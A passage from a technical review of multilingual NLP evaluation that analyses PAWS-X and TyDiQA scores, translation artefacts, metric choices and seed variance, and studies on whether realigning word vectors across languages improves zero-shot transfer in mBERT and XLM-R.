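The bag-of-words model has the smallest gap because it learned almost nothing even in English, where it barely beats a baseline that always answers "not a paraphrase". Under translate-train, its mean over the other six languages falls below that baseline. For mBERT, comparing scores with the baseline is more informative than the gap. Its English score is 38.9 points above the baseline's 54.6%, and its zero-shot mean is 24.0 points above. By this measure, about 62% of what the model gained from the English training pairs carried over to the other languages, with a lower share in Chinese, Japanese and Korean than in the three European languages.

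Machine-translated training data recovered part of the loss. Translate-train added 5.6 points to the zero-shot mean, and merged training added another 3.0. Merged training uses each training pair in seven languages, or 345,807 examples in total. The improvement could come from the variety of wording as well as from training in the target language.

### When one name becomes two

Translating the sentences separately led to inconsistent names. One English pair, labelled "not a paraphrase", is about a character called Derek. In the first sentence he must become a vampire attacker "to defeat Slovak", and in the second he must defeat a vampire assassin "to become Slovak".

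Both English sentences use the word "Slovak". A translator who sees only "defeat Slovak" will probably read the word as a name, and one who sees only "become Slovak" as a nationality. So the German version has "Slovak" in the first sentence and "Slowake", the German noun for a Slovak man, in the second. The French and Spanish translators wrote "Slovak" both times. The German version also translates both "vampire attacker" and "vampire assassin" as "Vampirjäger", or vampire hunter. The two German sentences therefore share different words from the two English ones, although the pair has the same label.

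The inconsistency may do little harm in this pair. A model that failed to connect "Slovak" with "Slowake" would be more likely to answer "not a paraphrase", which is correct. The inconsistency matters more when the sentences are paraphrases. In another pair, both English sentences state that the Four Rivers Council and the Audubon Council merged to form the Shawnee Trails Council. The first Chinese translation keeps the three names in English, while the second translates them into Chinese. To recognise the paraphrase, a model has to match "Four Rivers" with "四河" (literally "four rivers").

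This item accidentally requires cross-lingual knowledge that a normal PAWS-X item does not. A wrong answer is little evidence about a model's sensitivity to Chinese word order. Yang and colleagues don't report how many such pairs there are, so it is unclear how much they lower the scores. The English data has none of this noise, so some of the transfer gap may come from the translations.

### Items that fail in every language

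For each test item, Yang and colleagues counted the languages in which their best model (mBERT with merged training) answered correctly.

| Languages right, out of seven | Items | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1,234 | 61.7% |
| 5 or 6 | 542 | 27.1% |
| 3 or 4 | 140 | 7.0% |
| 1 or 2 | 52 | 2.6% |
| 0 | 32 | 1.6% |

If the model's errors in different languages were independent, it would get 41% of items right in all seven languages (the product of its seven accuracies) and almost none wrong in all seven. The actual figures were 61.7% and 1.6%, so the errors overlap a great deal. This overlap is not good evidence of alignment. It could arise because the model processes translations in similar ways, but some items are also harder than others, and seven separate models with no shared vectors would probably fail on many of the same ones too.

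Most of the 32 items that failed everywhere are hard or highly ambiguous, and some have wrong labels or were garbled when the English pair was generated. In one pair, the first sentence has "Sarah married Lea Thomas Wright Hill", while in the second Thomas Wright Hill married Sarah Lea. The pair is labelled "paraphrase", although the swap moved Sarah's surname to her husband. In another, the Latin title "comes" (count) and the word "title" were swapped, producing the nonsensical phrase "where he probably comes 'title'", which the fluency check should have caught.

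The 542 items that the model got wrong in one or two languages matter more for the score, since they account for between a third and a half of all its errors. For items that the model got right in about half the languages, the researchers traced some failures to translation noise, such as inconsistent names.

Bad labels don't seem to be common. Michail, Clematide and Opitz (2024), in *PARAPHRASUS*, had Llama 3 8B relabel the English training pairs using three different prompts. They found some doubtful original labels. But XLM-R did worse on a broad set of paraphrase tests when trained on the new labels than on the original ones, even when a pair counted as a paraphrase only if all three prompts agreed. They concluded that the PAWS labels are mostly good.

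### What the test measures directly

In the standard version of PAWS-X, a model never compares words from two languages, apart from accidents like the Chinese names, though some researchers regard the benchmark as a stricter test of word alignment between languages than XNLI. A French item consists of two French sentences. In one, a man asks for a passport to return to England through Scotland, and in the other he wants to return to Scotland through England. The model has to detect that the two places have swapped roles. Zhang and Yang accordingly describe the datasets as a way to measure sensitivity to word order and structure.

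This skill can transfer to languages that a model has hardly seen. In *On the Evaluation Practices in Multilingual NLP*, Choenni, Rajaee and colleagues (2024) machine-translated the test set and evaluated XLM-R in 196 languages. XLM-R averaged 29 points above random guessing in the 106 languages absent from its pretraining data. The researchers also trained an LSTM on only the English task data, using word vectors aligned across languages. It scored between 57% and 61% in the 16 languages they reported, so aligned word vectors in a simple model can't explain XLM-R's result.

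One possible explanation is that XLM-R can match identical words within a pair and detect which have moved, even if it has learned little about their meaning. Familiar names and similarities to languages in the pretraining data may help it determine whether the move changes the meaning of the sentence. Machine translation may also help by keeping the sentences close to English in structure. In each case, a high score would require less knowledge of the language than it seems to. Choenni and colleagues themselves question whether unseen languages benefit much from multilingual pretraining.

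The skill is also narrower than the name "paraphrase identification" suggests. Michail and colleagues fine-tuned the smaller XLM-R on the English PAWS pairs. It got only 15.2% of PAWS-X items wrong but did much worse on sentences from other sources:

- It called 26.7% of neutral or contradictory XNLI pairs paraphrases.
- It did the same with 46.6% of pairs that people had rated 3 or lower on a five-point scale of similarity.
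- On 338 pairs of very similar sentences that the researchers labelled themselves, it was wrong 54.1% of the time. Always answering "not a paraphrase" would have been wrong 32% of the time.

PAWS contains hardly any pairs whose sentences differ obviously, so the model had little chance to learn that sentences with different words usually differ in meaning. When the researchers replaced the second sentence in a quarter of the non-paraphrase training pairs with a random one, the error on the XNLI pairs fell to 20.8%, but replacing it in three quarters raised the error to 67.4%. They were not certain why the original model generalised so badly.

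The translations do allow a direct test across languages, because a German sentence can be paired with the Japanese version of its partner. Fedorova and Musatow (2024), in *Cross-lingual paraphrase identification*, ran such a test with LaBSE, an encoder designed to give translations similar vectors, after further training on five of the PAWS-X languages. LaBSE encodes each sentence separately, and they classified a pair by how close its two vectors were. Accuracy was 78.3% for pairs in one language and only slightly lower, 77.4%, for paraphrases across languages. The method works across languages only if the vectors are comparable between them. A standard PAWS-X score doesn't depend on that, since mBERT and XLM-R read both sentences together and both are in the same language.

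## TyDiQA gold passage: finding answers in text written in each language

Unlike XNLI and PAWS-X, which consist of English sentences and their translations, TyDi QA contains no translated text. Clark, Choi and colleagues (2020) had people write its questions directly in 11 languages: Arabic, Bengali, English, Finnish, Indonesian, Japanese, Korean, Russian, Swahili, Telugu and Thai. They avoided translation because translated text tends to keep features of the English original, which can make transfer look easier than it is. They also chose languages that build words and sentences very differently. For example, a typical Finnish noun has about 140 forms, and Thai rarely uses spaces.

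### Questions whose writers did not know the answer

The researchers collected the data in three steps:

1. An annotator reads the first 100 characters of a Wikipedia article and writes a question that this text doesn't answer and that the annotator would like to have answered. The text serves only as inspiration. After reading "Apple is a fruit", someone might ask what disease Steve Jobs died of.
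2. A Google search for the question, restricted to Wikipedia in the same language, supplies the top-ranked article.
3. An annotator marks the paragraph that answers the question, if there is one, and then the shortest piece of text that still answers it, ideally one to three words. For a yes-or-no question, the annotator chooses "yes" or "no" instead.

The full dataset has about 204,000 questions. One annotator labelled each training question, and three labelled each development and test question. Annotators found an answer paragraph in the paired Wikipedia article for 76% of the Arabic questions but only 24% of the Swahili ones, partly because Wikipedia has much less content in some languages.

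In the first of the two main tasks, a model receives the whole article and has to pick the paragraph with the answer. In the second, it has to give the short answer itself. Both tasks also require it to recognise when the article has no answer. The gold-passage version, which most research on cross-lingual transfer uses, is simpler. It removes:

- the rest of the article, so that the model sees only the paragraph with the answer
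- all questions without an answer
- Thai and Japanese, because some existing software relies on spaces to separate words.

The evaluation questions are those for which at least two annotators marked an answer. Clark and colleagues set aside one annotator's answer to estimate human performance and scored models against the remaining answers. According to *QAmeleon* (Agrawal, Alberti and colleagues, 2022), the gold-passage version has 49,881 training and 5,077 evaluation questions.

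The labels seem fairly reliable, though the evidence covers only two languages. Linguists checked 200 Finnish and Russian development questions and judged 93% of the short answers correct. Only 85% of the "unanswerable" labels were correct, and in every error the annotator had missed an answer. These errors can leave usable questions out of the gold-passage version, but they don't give it wrong answers. A second group of annotators checked the development and test questions in every language except Finnish and Swahili.

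### Exact match and F1

The gold-passage version uses the scoring rules of SQuAD, the English question-answering dataset. Exact match ignores differences in capitals, punctuation and English articles. F1 depends on how many words the model's answer shares with the reference answer:

precision = shared words / words in the model's answer

recall = shared words / words in the reference answer

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

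One English question in TyDi QA is "What are the types of matter?", and the reference answer is "solid, liquid, gas, and plasma". A model that marks only "solid, liquid, gas" has a precision of 1, because all three words are in the reference, and a recall of 0.6, because the reference has five words. Its F1 is 2 · 1 · 0.6 / 1.6 = 0.75, and its exact match is 0. A model that marks the full answer plus the next three words of the paragraph ("Many other states") gets almost the same F1, 0.77, although it found all four types.

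If a question has several reference answers, the model's answer is scored against the closest one. This allows for reasonable differences, but it can also reward mistakes. For a Russian question about when Valentino Rossi won his first title, two annotators correctly chose 1997 and one chose 2001, a year that stood out in a long list. If 2001 remained among the reference answers, a model that chose it would get full marks.

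The choice of metric can change a comparison considerably. Hu and colleagues found that, after fine-tuning on TyDiQA's English questions, XLM-R beat mBERT by 5.4 points in F1 (65.1 against 59.7) but by only 1.1 in exact match (45.0 against 43.9). XLM-R's transfer gap was 7.2 points in F1 and 13.3 in exact match. Outside English, the model probably often found roughly the right place but started or ended the answer at the wrong word.

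### Fewer words to match

SQuAD's question writers saw the paragraph with the answer and often reused its words. *On the Cross-lingual Transferability of Monolingual Representations* (Artetxe, Ruder and Yogatama, 2019) introduced XQuAD, which consists of 1,190 SQuAD questions and their paragraphs, professionally translated into ten languages. MLQA translates SQuAD-like English questions into six languages and pairs them with Wikipedia passages in those languages.

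Clark and colleagues measured the average number of words a question shares with the 200 characters around its answer, excluding the 100 most frequent words.

| Dataset | Arabic | English | Russian |
|---|---|---|---|
| XQuAD | 1.29 | 1.52 | 1.13 |
| MLQA | 0.61 | 0.91 | not included |
| TyDiQA gold passage | 0.26 | 0.38 | 0.16 |

When a question shares words with the passage, a model can use them as a shortcut to the answer. Suppose the question is "When did the museum's east wing open?" and the passage contains several dates, one of them in the sentence "The east wing of the museum opened in 1987." The model can pick the sentence that shares the most words with the question and return its date. Like the overlap shortcut in XNLI, this requires no alignment between languages. In TyDiQA, most questions share no words with the text near the answer, so this shortcut often can't be used.

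Part of the low overlap comes from grammar. In one Russian example, the question asks how far "Уран" (Uranus) is from "Земли" (Earth), while the article has "Ураном" and "Землёй", the same names with different case endings. These don't count as matches, but a model that splits words into pieces may still match the stems. But case endings can't explain why the datasets differ within one language, and English, which has few endings, shows the same contrast.

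Other mismatches are harder to resolve. An Arabic question and its article spell Mozart's name differently, and both spellings are correct. To find the answer, a model has to link both spellings to the same person. It could fail because it has learned too little Arabic, even if its Arabic and English vectors are well aligned.

A model can still use a different shortcut. If a question begins with "when" and the paragraph has only one date, the model can answer without understanding the rest of the question. Removing the rest of the article makes this easier, because a single paragraph has fewer dates, places and people to choose from. In the English development data, 37% of questions use "when", "where" or "who". Like the negation shortcut in XNLI, this one requires alignment for only a few words, in this case the question words.

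### Three training protocols under one name

Published TyDiQA scores come from models trained in at least three ways. The table gives mBERT's F1 under each. Clark and colleagues ran the first two, and Hu and colleagues the third.

| Labelled training data | Examples | English | Mean of the other eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| TyDiQA, all nine languages | 49,881 | 76.8 | 79.0 |
| SQuAD, English only | 87,599 | 73.4 | 56.4 |
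| TyDiQA, English only | 3,696 | 75.3 | 57.7 |

mBERT scored 79.0 after training on labelled examples in every test language, so this is not a zero-shot result. Those examples raised its score outside English by more than 21 points compared with either kind of English-only training, so treating 79.0 as a measure of mBERT's ability to transfer from English would greatly overestimate that ability.

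Comparing scores from different training setups can also understate zero-shot transfer. *XTREME-R* (Ruder, Constant and colleagues, 2021), a revised version of the XTREME suite, reports a zero-shot F1 of 80.1 for mT5-XXL, a multilingual model with 13 billion parameters. That is about one point above mBERT's 79.0, but mBERT had trained on about 46,000 labelled examples in the eight languages other than English, and mT5-XXL had trained on none of these. The mT5-XXL average also includes English, while the mBERT average does not.

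Training on English examples from SQuAD or from TyDiQA gave similar results, although SQuAD has almost 24 times as many. TyDiQA's examples must therefore have been much more useful on average. The results may not be similar for other models, so we can use zero-shot scores to tell which of two models transfers better only if both had the same training data.

### How much of the loss comes from language

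A SQuAD-trained model may do badly on Telugu questions because of the language, but also because TyDiQA's questions differ from SQuAD's. The English scores give an estimate of how much the different questions matter. SQuAD-trained mBERT scored 84.5 on XQuAD's English questions, 73.4 on TyDiQA's English questions and 56.4 on average in TyDiQA's other languages. The 11.1-point drop between the two English sets is about 40% of the total drop of 28.1 points.

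The 11.1 points are a rough estimate and don't measure the effect of question style alone. Ruder and colleagues fine-tuned the model that scored 84.5, while the TyDiQA scores are averages over five models from Clark and colleagues. Another run, by Hu and colleagues, scored 83.5 on the same XQuAD questions. The two datasets also have different paragraphs and topics.

Clark and colleagues attribute the drop in English to style and conclude that SQuAD's question-answer pairs have "very limited value" for training models to answer questions like theirs. Scores from the other training protocols suggest a smaller effect. Training on TyDiQA's own English questions gave 75.3 in English, and training on all nine languages gave 76.8, so SQuAD training was only two to three points behind. A larger set of TyDiQA-style English questions might have widened that difference.

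The human scores indicate what else could be responsible. For SQuAD, Hu and colleagues list a human F1 of 91.2.

| Test questions | SQuAD-trained mBERT | Human estimate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| XQuAD, English | 84.5 | 91.2 (from SQuAD) | 6.7 |
| TyDiQA, English | 73.4 | 84.2 | 10.8 |
| TyDiQA, other eight languages | 56.4 | 90.9 | 34.5 |

People also scored seven points lower on TyDiQA's English questions than on SQuAD. The questions may be harder, or annotators may disagree more about where an answer starts and ends. The answer to a question such as "What is sugar made from?" could be a chemical formula or a plant. Between the two English tests, mBERT's score fell only about four points more than people's did.

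Human scores in the other eight languages are as high as on SQuAD, so the questions in those languages may not be as hard as the English ones. On TyDiQA, mBERT scores 17.0 points lower in those languages than in English, and its gap to human performance is 23.7 points wider. Language therefore probably accounts for more of the total drop than the 60% that the simple calculation implies.

Even this loss may only partly reflect poor understanding of the languages. Agrawal, Alberti and colleagues fine-tuned mT5-XL, a smaller version of mT5-XXL, and obtained an average F1 of 74.2 with English examples only and 79.8 with five labelled examples per language. Five examples can hardly teach a model a language such as Telugu, but they may have shown it what a typical answer looks like in each language. Because mT5 writes out its answers instead of marking them in the paragraph, the examples may also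 have kept it from answering in English.

### Comparing one language with another

Clark and colleagues say that scores in different languages can't be compared, because each language has its own questions, its own annotators and a Wikipedia of different size and quality. Their estimates of human performance range from 82.0 in Korean to 97.1 in Telugu. After training on all nine languages, mBERT scored 81.7 in Arabic and 76.2 in Russian. Those scores differ by only 5.5 points, but the Arabic score was 4.1 points below the human estimate and the Russian score was 20.1 points below.

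This undermines the transfer gap as a measure of transfer. The formula gives 84.2 − 90.9 = −6.7 points for the human estimates. Different people answered different questions, and the English ones were harder to score well on, so this gap doesn't reflect transfer between languages. A model's gap includes the same difference in difficulty, so it probably understates how much the model loses outside English.

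XLM-R, fine-tuned on labelled examples only in English, scored higher in Indonesian (77.4) than in English (71.5). Hu and colleagues suggest that Indonesian Wikipedia passages may be less complex, so the higher score may not mean that the model is better at answering questions in Indonesian.

Comparisons within one language avoid this problem. Two models can take the same Finnish test, or one model can take it after different kinds of training. TyDiQA is well suited to the second kind of comparison, and so to the ratio that Turc and colleagues proposed, because it has original training questions in every language instead of machine translations. The F1 scores that Hu and colleagues report for mBERT give these ratios:

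| Language | English training | Training in the language | Ratio | Training questions in the language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telugu | 49.6 | 80.2 | 62% | 5,563 |
| Bengali | 49.3 | 71.1 | 69% | 2,390 |
| Swahili | 57.5 | 75.0 | 77% | 2,755 |
| Arabic | 62.2 | 80.5 | 77% | 14,805 |
| Finnish | 59.7 | 75.6 | 79% | 6,855 |
| Indonesian | 64.8 | 81.3 | 80% | 5,702 |
| Russian | 60.0 | 72.1 | 83% | 6,490 |
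| Korean | 58.8 | 59.0 | 100% | 1,625 |

The ratio also has a weakness, because the training sets differ so much in size. Korean appears to show perfect transfer, but it has the smallest training set. With more Korean examples, the model would probably have scored above 59.0 and the ratio would have fallen. Telugu's low ratio is harder to explain by training-set size, since Russian has a training set of similar size and a ratio 21 points higher.

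### Small test sets and unstable runs

Hu and colleagues list 323 questions for TyDiQA's smallest test set, but the gold-passage sets for Bengali and Korean appear to be smaller. Agrawal, Alberti and colleagues count 113 evaluation questions in Bengali and 276 in Korean. *Indic-Transformers* (2020), a comparison of models for Indian languages, also lists 113 for Bengali. The figure of 323 may include unanswerable questions, since the full Bengali development set has 328 questions and only about 35% have a short answer.

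Bengali has only 113 questions, so an exact-match score of 45% has a margin of error of about nine points either way, compared with three for Arabic, which has 921. The usual average gives every language equal weight. If a model scored 45% in each of the eight languages, the average would have a margin of about 1.8 points, and Bengali would contribute roughly 40% of the sampling variance with just over 2% of the questions.

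Scores vary more between fine-tuning runs than on XNLI, probably because there are only 3,696 training examples. Over three runs with only English examples, mT5-XL's average F1 had a standard deviation of 2.6 points. XLM-R's average on XNLI, which has more than 100 times as many training examples, had a standard deviation of 0.2. Adding five examples per language reduced mT5-XL's standard deviation to 0.4.

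Hu and colleagues and, a year later, Ruder and colleagues both fine-tuned mBERT and XLM-R on TyDiQA's English questions. Their results show how much scores for the same models can vary.

| Model and F1 score | Hu and colleagues | Ruder and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| mBERT, English | 75.3 | 69.4 |
| mBERT, mean of the other eight | 57.7 | 57.0 |
| mBERT, transfer gap | 17.6 | 12.4 |
| XLM-R, English | 71.5 | 69.2 |
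| XLM-R, Korean | 31.9 | 58.0 |

For mBERT, the gap shrank by five points, almost entirely because the English score fell. The second model also scored slightly lower outside English, even though a smaller gap is usually taken to mean better transfer.

The 26-point change in XLM-R's Korean score is too large to be ordinary variation between runs. One possible cause is an error in converting word pieces back into text, which would cut answers off in the wrong place. The earlier run's exact-match score of only 10.9% fits that explanation but doesn't prove it. If the Korean score in that run had been 58.0, XLM-R's transfer gap would have been 3.9 points instead of 7.2.

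## How alignment is measured and whether better alignment brings better scores

Benchmark scores also depend on things such as shortcuts and translation errors, so researchers measure alignment separately from any task. They can then check whether scores are higher for better-aligned languages, or train a model for better alignment and test it again.

### Searching for translations

The usual measure for words works as follows:

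1. Collect sentences and their translations, such as "I ate the apple" and "Ich habe den Apfel gegessen".
2. Find the words that translate each other, here "apple" and "Apfel" or "ate" and "gegessen". A bilingual dictionary can supply these pairs, or a program such as FastAlign can estimate them from a large set of translated sentences.
3. Run each sentence through the encoder and keep the vectors of the paired words. A word's vector depends on its sentence, so "like" has one vector in "I would like to leave" and another in "He talks like a lawyer".
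4. For each English word, search the other words for the one with the most similar vector.
5. Report top-1 accuracy, the percentage of searches in which the most similar word is the translation.

Similarity usually means cosine similarity:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| · |v|)

It is 1 if two vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.

The result depends on which words the search includes. To measure weak alignment, researchers search only the words of the other language. To measure strong alignment, they search the words of both. Suppose an encoder produced these (invented) cosines for two English words and their Spanish translations, "perro" (dog) and "gato" (cat):

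| | dog | cat | perro | gato |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | – | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| cat | 0.7 | – | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| perro | 0.5 | 0.3 | – | 0.7 |
| gato | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | – |

Among the Spanish words, "perro" is closest to "dog" and "gato" is closest to "cat", so accuracy for weak alignment is 100%. When the search also includes English words, "dog" and "cat" are closest to each other, so accuracy for strong alignment is 0%. This encoder matches the words correctly but keeps the two languages in separate regions, so a classifier trained only on English vectors might not work on Spanish ones.

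Cao, Kitaev and Klein (2020), in *Multilingual Alignment of Contextual Word Representations*, used a harder version of the weak test, in which the search has to find the right word in the right sentence. They paired English with Bulgarian, German, Greek, Spanish and French and averaged the results over both search directions. mBERT succeeded in only 24.1% of cases. It succeeded in 35.3% when each word occurred just once, so that the search didn't have to pick out the right sentence.

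Sentence retrieval applies the same idea to whole sentences. Researchers average the word vectors in each sentence to get a sentence vector, then search for the translation in a fixed collection of translated sentences, such as Tatoeba or FLORES-200. They report how often the correct translation ranks first or in the top five. They also commonly report the mean reciprocal rank, the average of 1/rank, which is 1 if the translation always ranks first and 0.5 if it always ranks second.

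The similarity between translations is less informative on its own than a search for the translation among other sentences. Veitsman and colleagues found that in XLM-R, before any extra training, English sentences and their Spanish translations had an average cosine similarity of about 0.98. Unrelated sentences may be almost as similar, so this figure alone doesn't show that the languages are well aligned. A search avoids this problem because the translation has to be more similar than the alternatives.

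### Alignment and XNLI transfer across languages

Gaschi, Cerda and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the Relationship between Alignment and Cross-lingual Transfer in Multilingual Transformers*, tested directly whether better-aligned languages get better XNLI scores. They used mBERT, the smaller distilmBERT, and XLM-R in its base and large versions. For each model they measured the alignment of English with Arabic, Chinese, French, Russian and Spanish, fine-tuned the model on English XNLI data and tested it in all five languages. They repeated the fine-tuning with five random seeds, numbers that fix its random choices. Their measure of transfer was

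relative transfer = (target score − English score) / English score

For example, distilmBERT scored 76.0% in English and 58.2% in Arabic in one experiment, a relative change of −0.23. XLM-R large scored 87.9% in English and 81.9% in French, a relative change of −0.07. Values closer to zero mean better transfer.

Four models, five languages and five seeds gave 100 data points. The table lists the rank correlation between alignment and relative transfer on XNLI. A value of 1 would mean that sorting the points by alignment gives the same order as sorting them by transfer.

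| Vectors taken from | Weak, before fine-tuning | Weak, after | Strong, before | Strong, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last layer | 0.51 | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| Second-to-last layer | 0.74 | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.92 |

Gaschi and colleagues conclude that strong alignment generally correlates better with transfer than weak alignment does, but their evidence for XNLI is mixed. The difference is clearest in the last layer before fine-tuning, where the correlation is 0.86 for strong alignment and 0.51 for weak, though an appendix gives 0.74 instead of 0.86. The highest correlation in the table is for weak alignment. After fine-tuning, the second-to-last layer gives higher correlations than the last. This may be because an XNLI classifier uses only the final vector of a special token at the start of the input, which the last layer computes from all the word vectors in the layer before.

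The figures from after fine-tuning also need careful interpretation, because training on English XNLI data changes alignment. In the last layer of XLM-R large, strong alignment between English and Arabic rose to about 26 times its starting value, which was low. The correlations from before fine-tuning, which range from 0.51 to 0.86, are therefore more suitable for inferring from XNLI scores how well pretraining aligned the languages.

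These correlations are based on less evidence than 100 independent points would provide, because the points cover only 20 combinations of model and language, and changing the fine-tuning seed does not change a model's alignment before fine-tuning. The paper calculates its confidence intervals as if all 100 points were separate observations, so the intervals, such as 0.90 to 0.97 for the highest correlation, are probably too narrow.

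Similarity to English could also raise both alignment and XNLI scores. Spanish and French share an alphabet and many words with English, which may improve both even if neither affects the other. A larger model may also do better on both. When the model and language are fixed, only the seed varies, and Gaschi and colleagues observed that the correlation did not hold well across seeds, although the differences were small. They did not test PAWS-X or TyDiQA. On their other two tasks, part-of-speech tagging and named entity recognition, the correlations for strong alignment were 0.70 to 0.87.

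In *First Align, then Predict*, Muller, Elazar and colleagues (2021) went beyond correlation by replacing the pretrained weights of two of mBERT's 12 layers with random ones before fine-tuning. When they did this to the lowest two layers and fine-tuned the model to analyse English grammar, its score fell by 1.0 point in English and by an average of 15.8 points in other languages. Randomising the top two layers made little difference in English or the other languages. Randomising the lower layers also made the vectors of sentences and their translations less similar, and the researchers concluded that alignment is "at the root of" cross-lingual transfer.

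The experiment shows that transfer depends on the lower layers, but those layers may do more than align languages. For example, they may also encode how Russian word endings work. Fine-tuning on English could repair the damage for English but not for Russian, so Russian scores would fall even if alignment played no part. The study also did not test any of the three benchmarks.

### Training a model to bring translations together

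A more direct test is realignment, extra training on translated word or sentence pairs that brings their vectors closer together. Gaschi and colleagues used a loss that compares each translated pair, s and t, with all the other words in a batch:

L(s, t) = −½ · [ log( e^(cos(s,t)/T) / Σ e^(cos(s,h)/T) ) + log( e^(cos(s,t)/T) / Σ e^(cos(t,h)/T) ) ]

The first sum runs over every word h in the batch except s, and the second over every word except t. The constant T, set to 0.1, makes the loss more sensitive to small differences in similarity. Training minimises the average loss over all pairs.

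In the invented example above, the fraction for "dog" and "perro" is e⁵ / (e⁷ + e⁵ + e³), or about 0.12, and the loss is 2.14. The loss is high because "cat" is closer to "dog" than "perro" is. If training raised the cosine of each translated pair to 0.9 and lowered all the others to 0.3, the loss would fall to about 0.005. A version of the loss for weak alignment compares "dog" only with the Spanish words. The original cosines give a loss of only 0.13 in that version, so the model would have little left to learn.

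Cao and colleagues used an older loss, which adds up the squared distances between the vectors of translated words. An encoder could reduce this loss to zero by giving every word the same vector. To prevent this, they added a penalty for moving the English vectors away from their original positions, so the vectors of the other languages mostly move towards the English ones.

Realigning mBERT with 250,000 translated sentences per language from the European Parliament before fine-tuning it on English XNLI data raised its average accuracy in the five other languages from 70.8% to 73.6%. Greek and Bulgarian gained more than four points each and nearly matched translate-train. Accuracy in English hardly changed, so the transfer gap shrank from 9.6 to 6.5 points.

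That result came from a single seed. *Do Explicit Alignments Robustly Improve Multilingual Encoders?* (Wu and Dredze, 2020) compared four realignment methods over five seeds each, with up to a million translated sentences per language. One method was a variant of the squared-distance loss. Two used the newer kind of loss, one for weak and one for strong alignment. The fourth left the encoder unchanged and learned a separate mapping from each language's vectors to the English ones. None raised mBERT's XNLI average by more than 0.8 points, its standard deviation between seeds, and none improved XLM-R at all. Switching from the base to the large version of XLM-R added four points.

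Efimov, Boytsov and colleagues (2022), in *The Impact of Cross-Lingual Adjustment of Contextual Word Representations on Zero-Shot Transfer*, also used five seeds but found gains. They realigned mBERT with the squared-distance loss for one language at a time: Spanish, Russian, Vietnamese or Hindi. In a second version, they continued the realignment during fine-tuning so that fine-tuning would not undo it. Gaschi and colleagues tried realignment either before or during fine-tuning. The table gives average XNLI accuracy in percent. The averages cover different sets of languages, so only figures in the same row are comparable.

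| Study and model | Seeds | No realignment | Before fine-tuning | During fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cao and colleagues, mBERT | 1 | 70.8 | 73.6 | – |
| Wu and Dredze, mBERT | 5 | 70.1 | 69.7 to 70.8 | – |
| Wu and Dredze, XLM-R base | 5 | 76.4 | 73.4 to 76.1 | – |
| Efimov and colleagues, mBERT | 5 | 67.7 | 69.2 | 71.0 (also before) |
| Gaschi and colleagues, distilmBERT | 5 | 64.2 | 64.3 | 65.0 |
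| Gaschi and colleagues, mBERT | 5 | 69.7 | 68.7 | 70.0 |
| Gaschi and colleagues, XLM-R base | 5 | 74.0 | 72.7 | 74.6 |

Differences between seeds probably don't explain all of the 2.8-point gain that Cao and colleagues found. If single runs have a standard deviation of 0.8 points, the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of about 1.1. Seed differences could explain the gains of about one point in Spanish and French. The choice of languages may matter more, since Wu and Dredze did not test Greek or Bulgarian, which had gained the most. Cao and colleagues also used development data in all the languages to choose between saved versions of a model, while Wu and Dredze used only English data.

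The later studies are harder to reconcile. Both tested mBERT on Spanish and Russian, with nearly the same starting scores. With realignment during fine-tuning, Efimov and colleagues' scores rose by 1.7 points in Spanish and 3.3 in Russian, while Gaschi and colleagues' scores did not rise in Spanish and rose by 0.5 in Russian. Efimov and colleagues realigned one language at a time with the squared-distance loss, and had already realigned the model before fine-tuning. Gaschi and colleagues realigned five languages together with the loss given above. No experiment has tested these differences separately, so it is unclear which of them matters.

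Efimov and colleagues report that all their XNLI gains are statistically significant, but their test averages the five runs before comparing results item by item, so it accounts for variation across test items but not fully for variation across seeds. The Hindi gain of 2.5 points from realignment before fine-tuning is probably real, but the Spanish gain of 0.6 points is small enough that it might not appear with another five seeds.

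Gaschi and colleagues found much larger gains on part-of-speech tagging than on XNLI. Realignment raised distilmBERT's tagging accuracy in Arabic from 51.0% to 66.8%, slightly above XLM-R large's. Alignment had correlated with transfer about as strongly on XNLI as on tagging, so a high correlation did not reliably predict that realignment would help.

They suggest that realignment helps mainly where alignment is low. Fine-tuning on English tagging data sharply reduced the alignment of the smaller models, by up to 96%, while fine-tuning on XNLI increased it. On this account, alignment matters for XNLI, but the models already have enough of it after ordinary fine-tuning.

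Efimov and colleagues describe nearly the opposite effect: they concluded that XNLI fine-tuning made the model forget some of its alignment. After fine-tuning, the distances between related English and Hindi words overlapped almost completely with the distances between unrelated ones. Both findings can be correct because the measures differ. The distances overlap if a translated pair in one part of the space is further apart than an unrelated pair in another part, but every word can still be closest to its own translation.

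### Question answering

Efimov and colleagues also tested question answering, using XQuAD, MLQA and TyDiQA's 812 Russian questions. After fine-tuning on SQuAD, mBERT scored an F1 of 67.05 on the TyDiQA questions without realignment and 67.03 with it. In eight comparisons where the question and the paragraph were in the same language, realignment never significantly raised the score and significantly lowered it in three.

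The Russian TyDiQA result is weaker evidence than it looks because sentence retrieval for Russian, measured on models fine-tuned for question answering, did not improve after realignment. There was therefore no gain in alignment that could have raised the score. Vietnamese and Hindi allow a better test, and the table gives their changes in retrieval (mean reciprocal rank) and XQuAD F1 after realignment.

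| Measure | Spanish | Russian | Vietnamese | Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence retrieval | +0.02 | −0.01 | +0.05 | +0.07 |
| Question and paragraph in this language | −1.60 | −0.14 | −0.55 | +0.25 |
| Question in this language, paragraph in English | −0.09 | +0.14 | +1.75 | +2.62 |

In Vietnamese and Hindi, better alignment helped when the question and the paragraph were in different languages but not when they were in the same one. According to the paper, this is because a question-answering model learns to compare the vectors of the question with those of possible answers. If both are in Hindi, the comparison can work even when Hindi vectors are unlike English ones, but if the question is in Hindi and the paragraph is in English, the model has to match words across languages.

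TyDiQA's gold-passage version always has the question and the paragraph in the same language. If the explanation is right, a model can do well on it with limited alignment, and improving the alignment may leave the score unchanged. The amount of realignment data also affected the two tasks differently. In experiments on Russian with 5,000 to 250,000 translated sentences, more data improved XNLI scores, while question answering scores were highest with about 5,000 sentences and fell with more.

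### Alignment and task training as separate goals

Veitsman and colleagues investigated why realignment so often fails to help. They trained the base version of XLM-R with three losses, using each loss alone and in every combination, for seven setups in total. One loss brought translated sentences together, one did something similar for word pieces, and one was the ordinary pretraining task of predicting hidden words. They applied each setup to four language pairs (German–English, English–Kazakh, Japanese–Kazakh and Korean–Kazakh), producing 28 models, and then fine-tuned each model on English data with three seeds.

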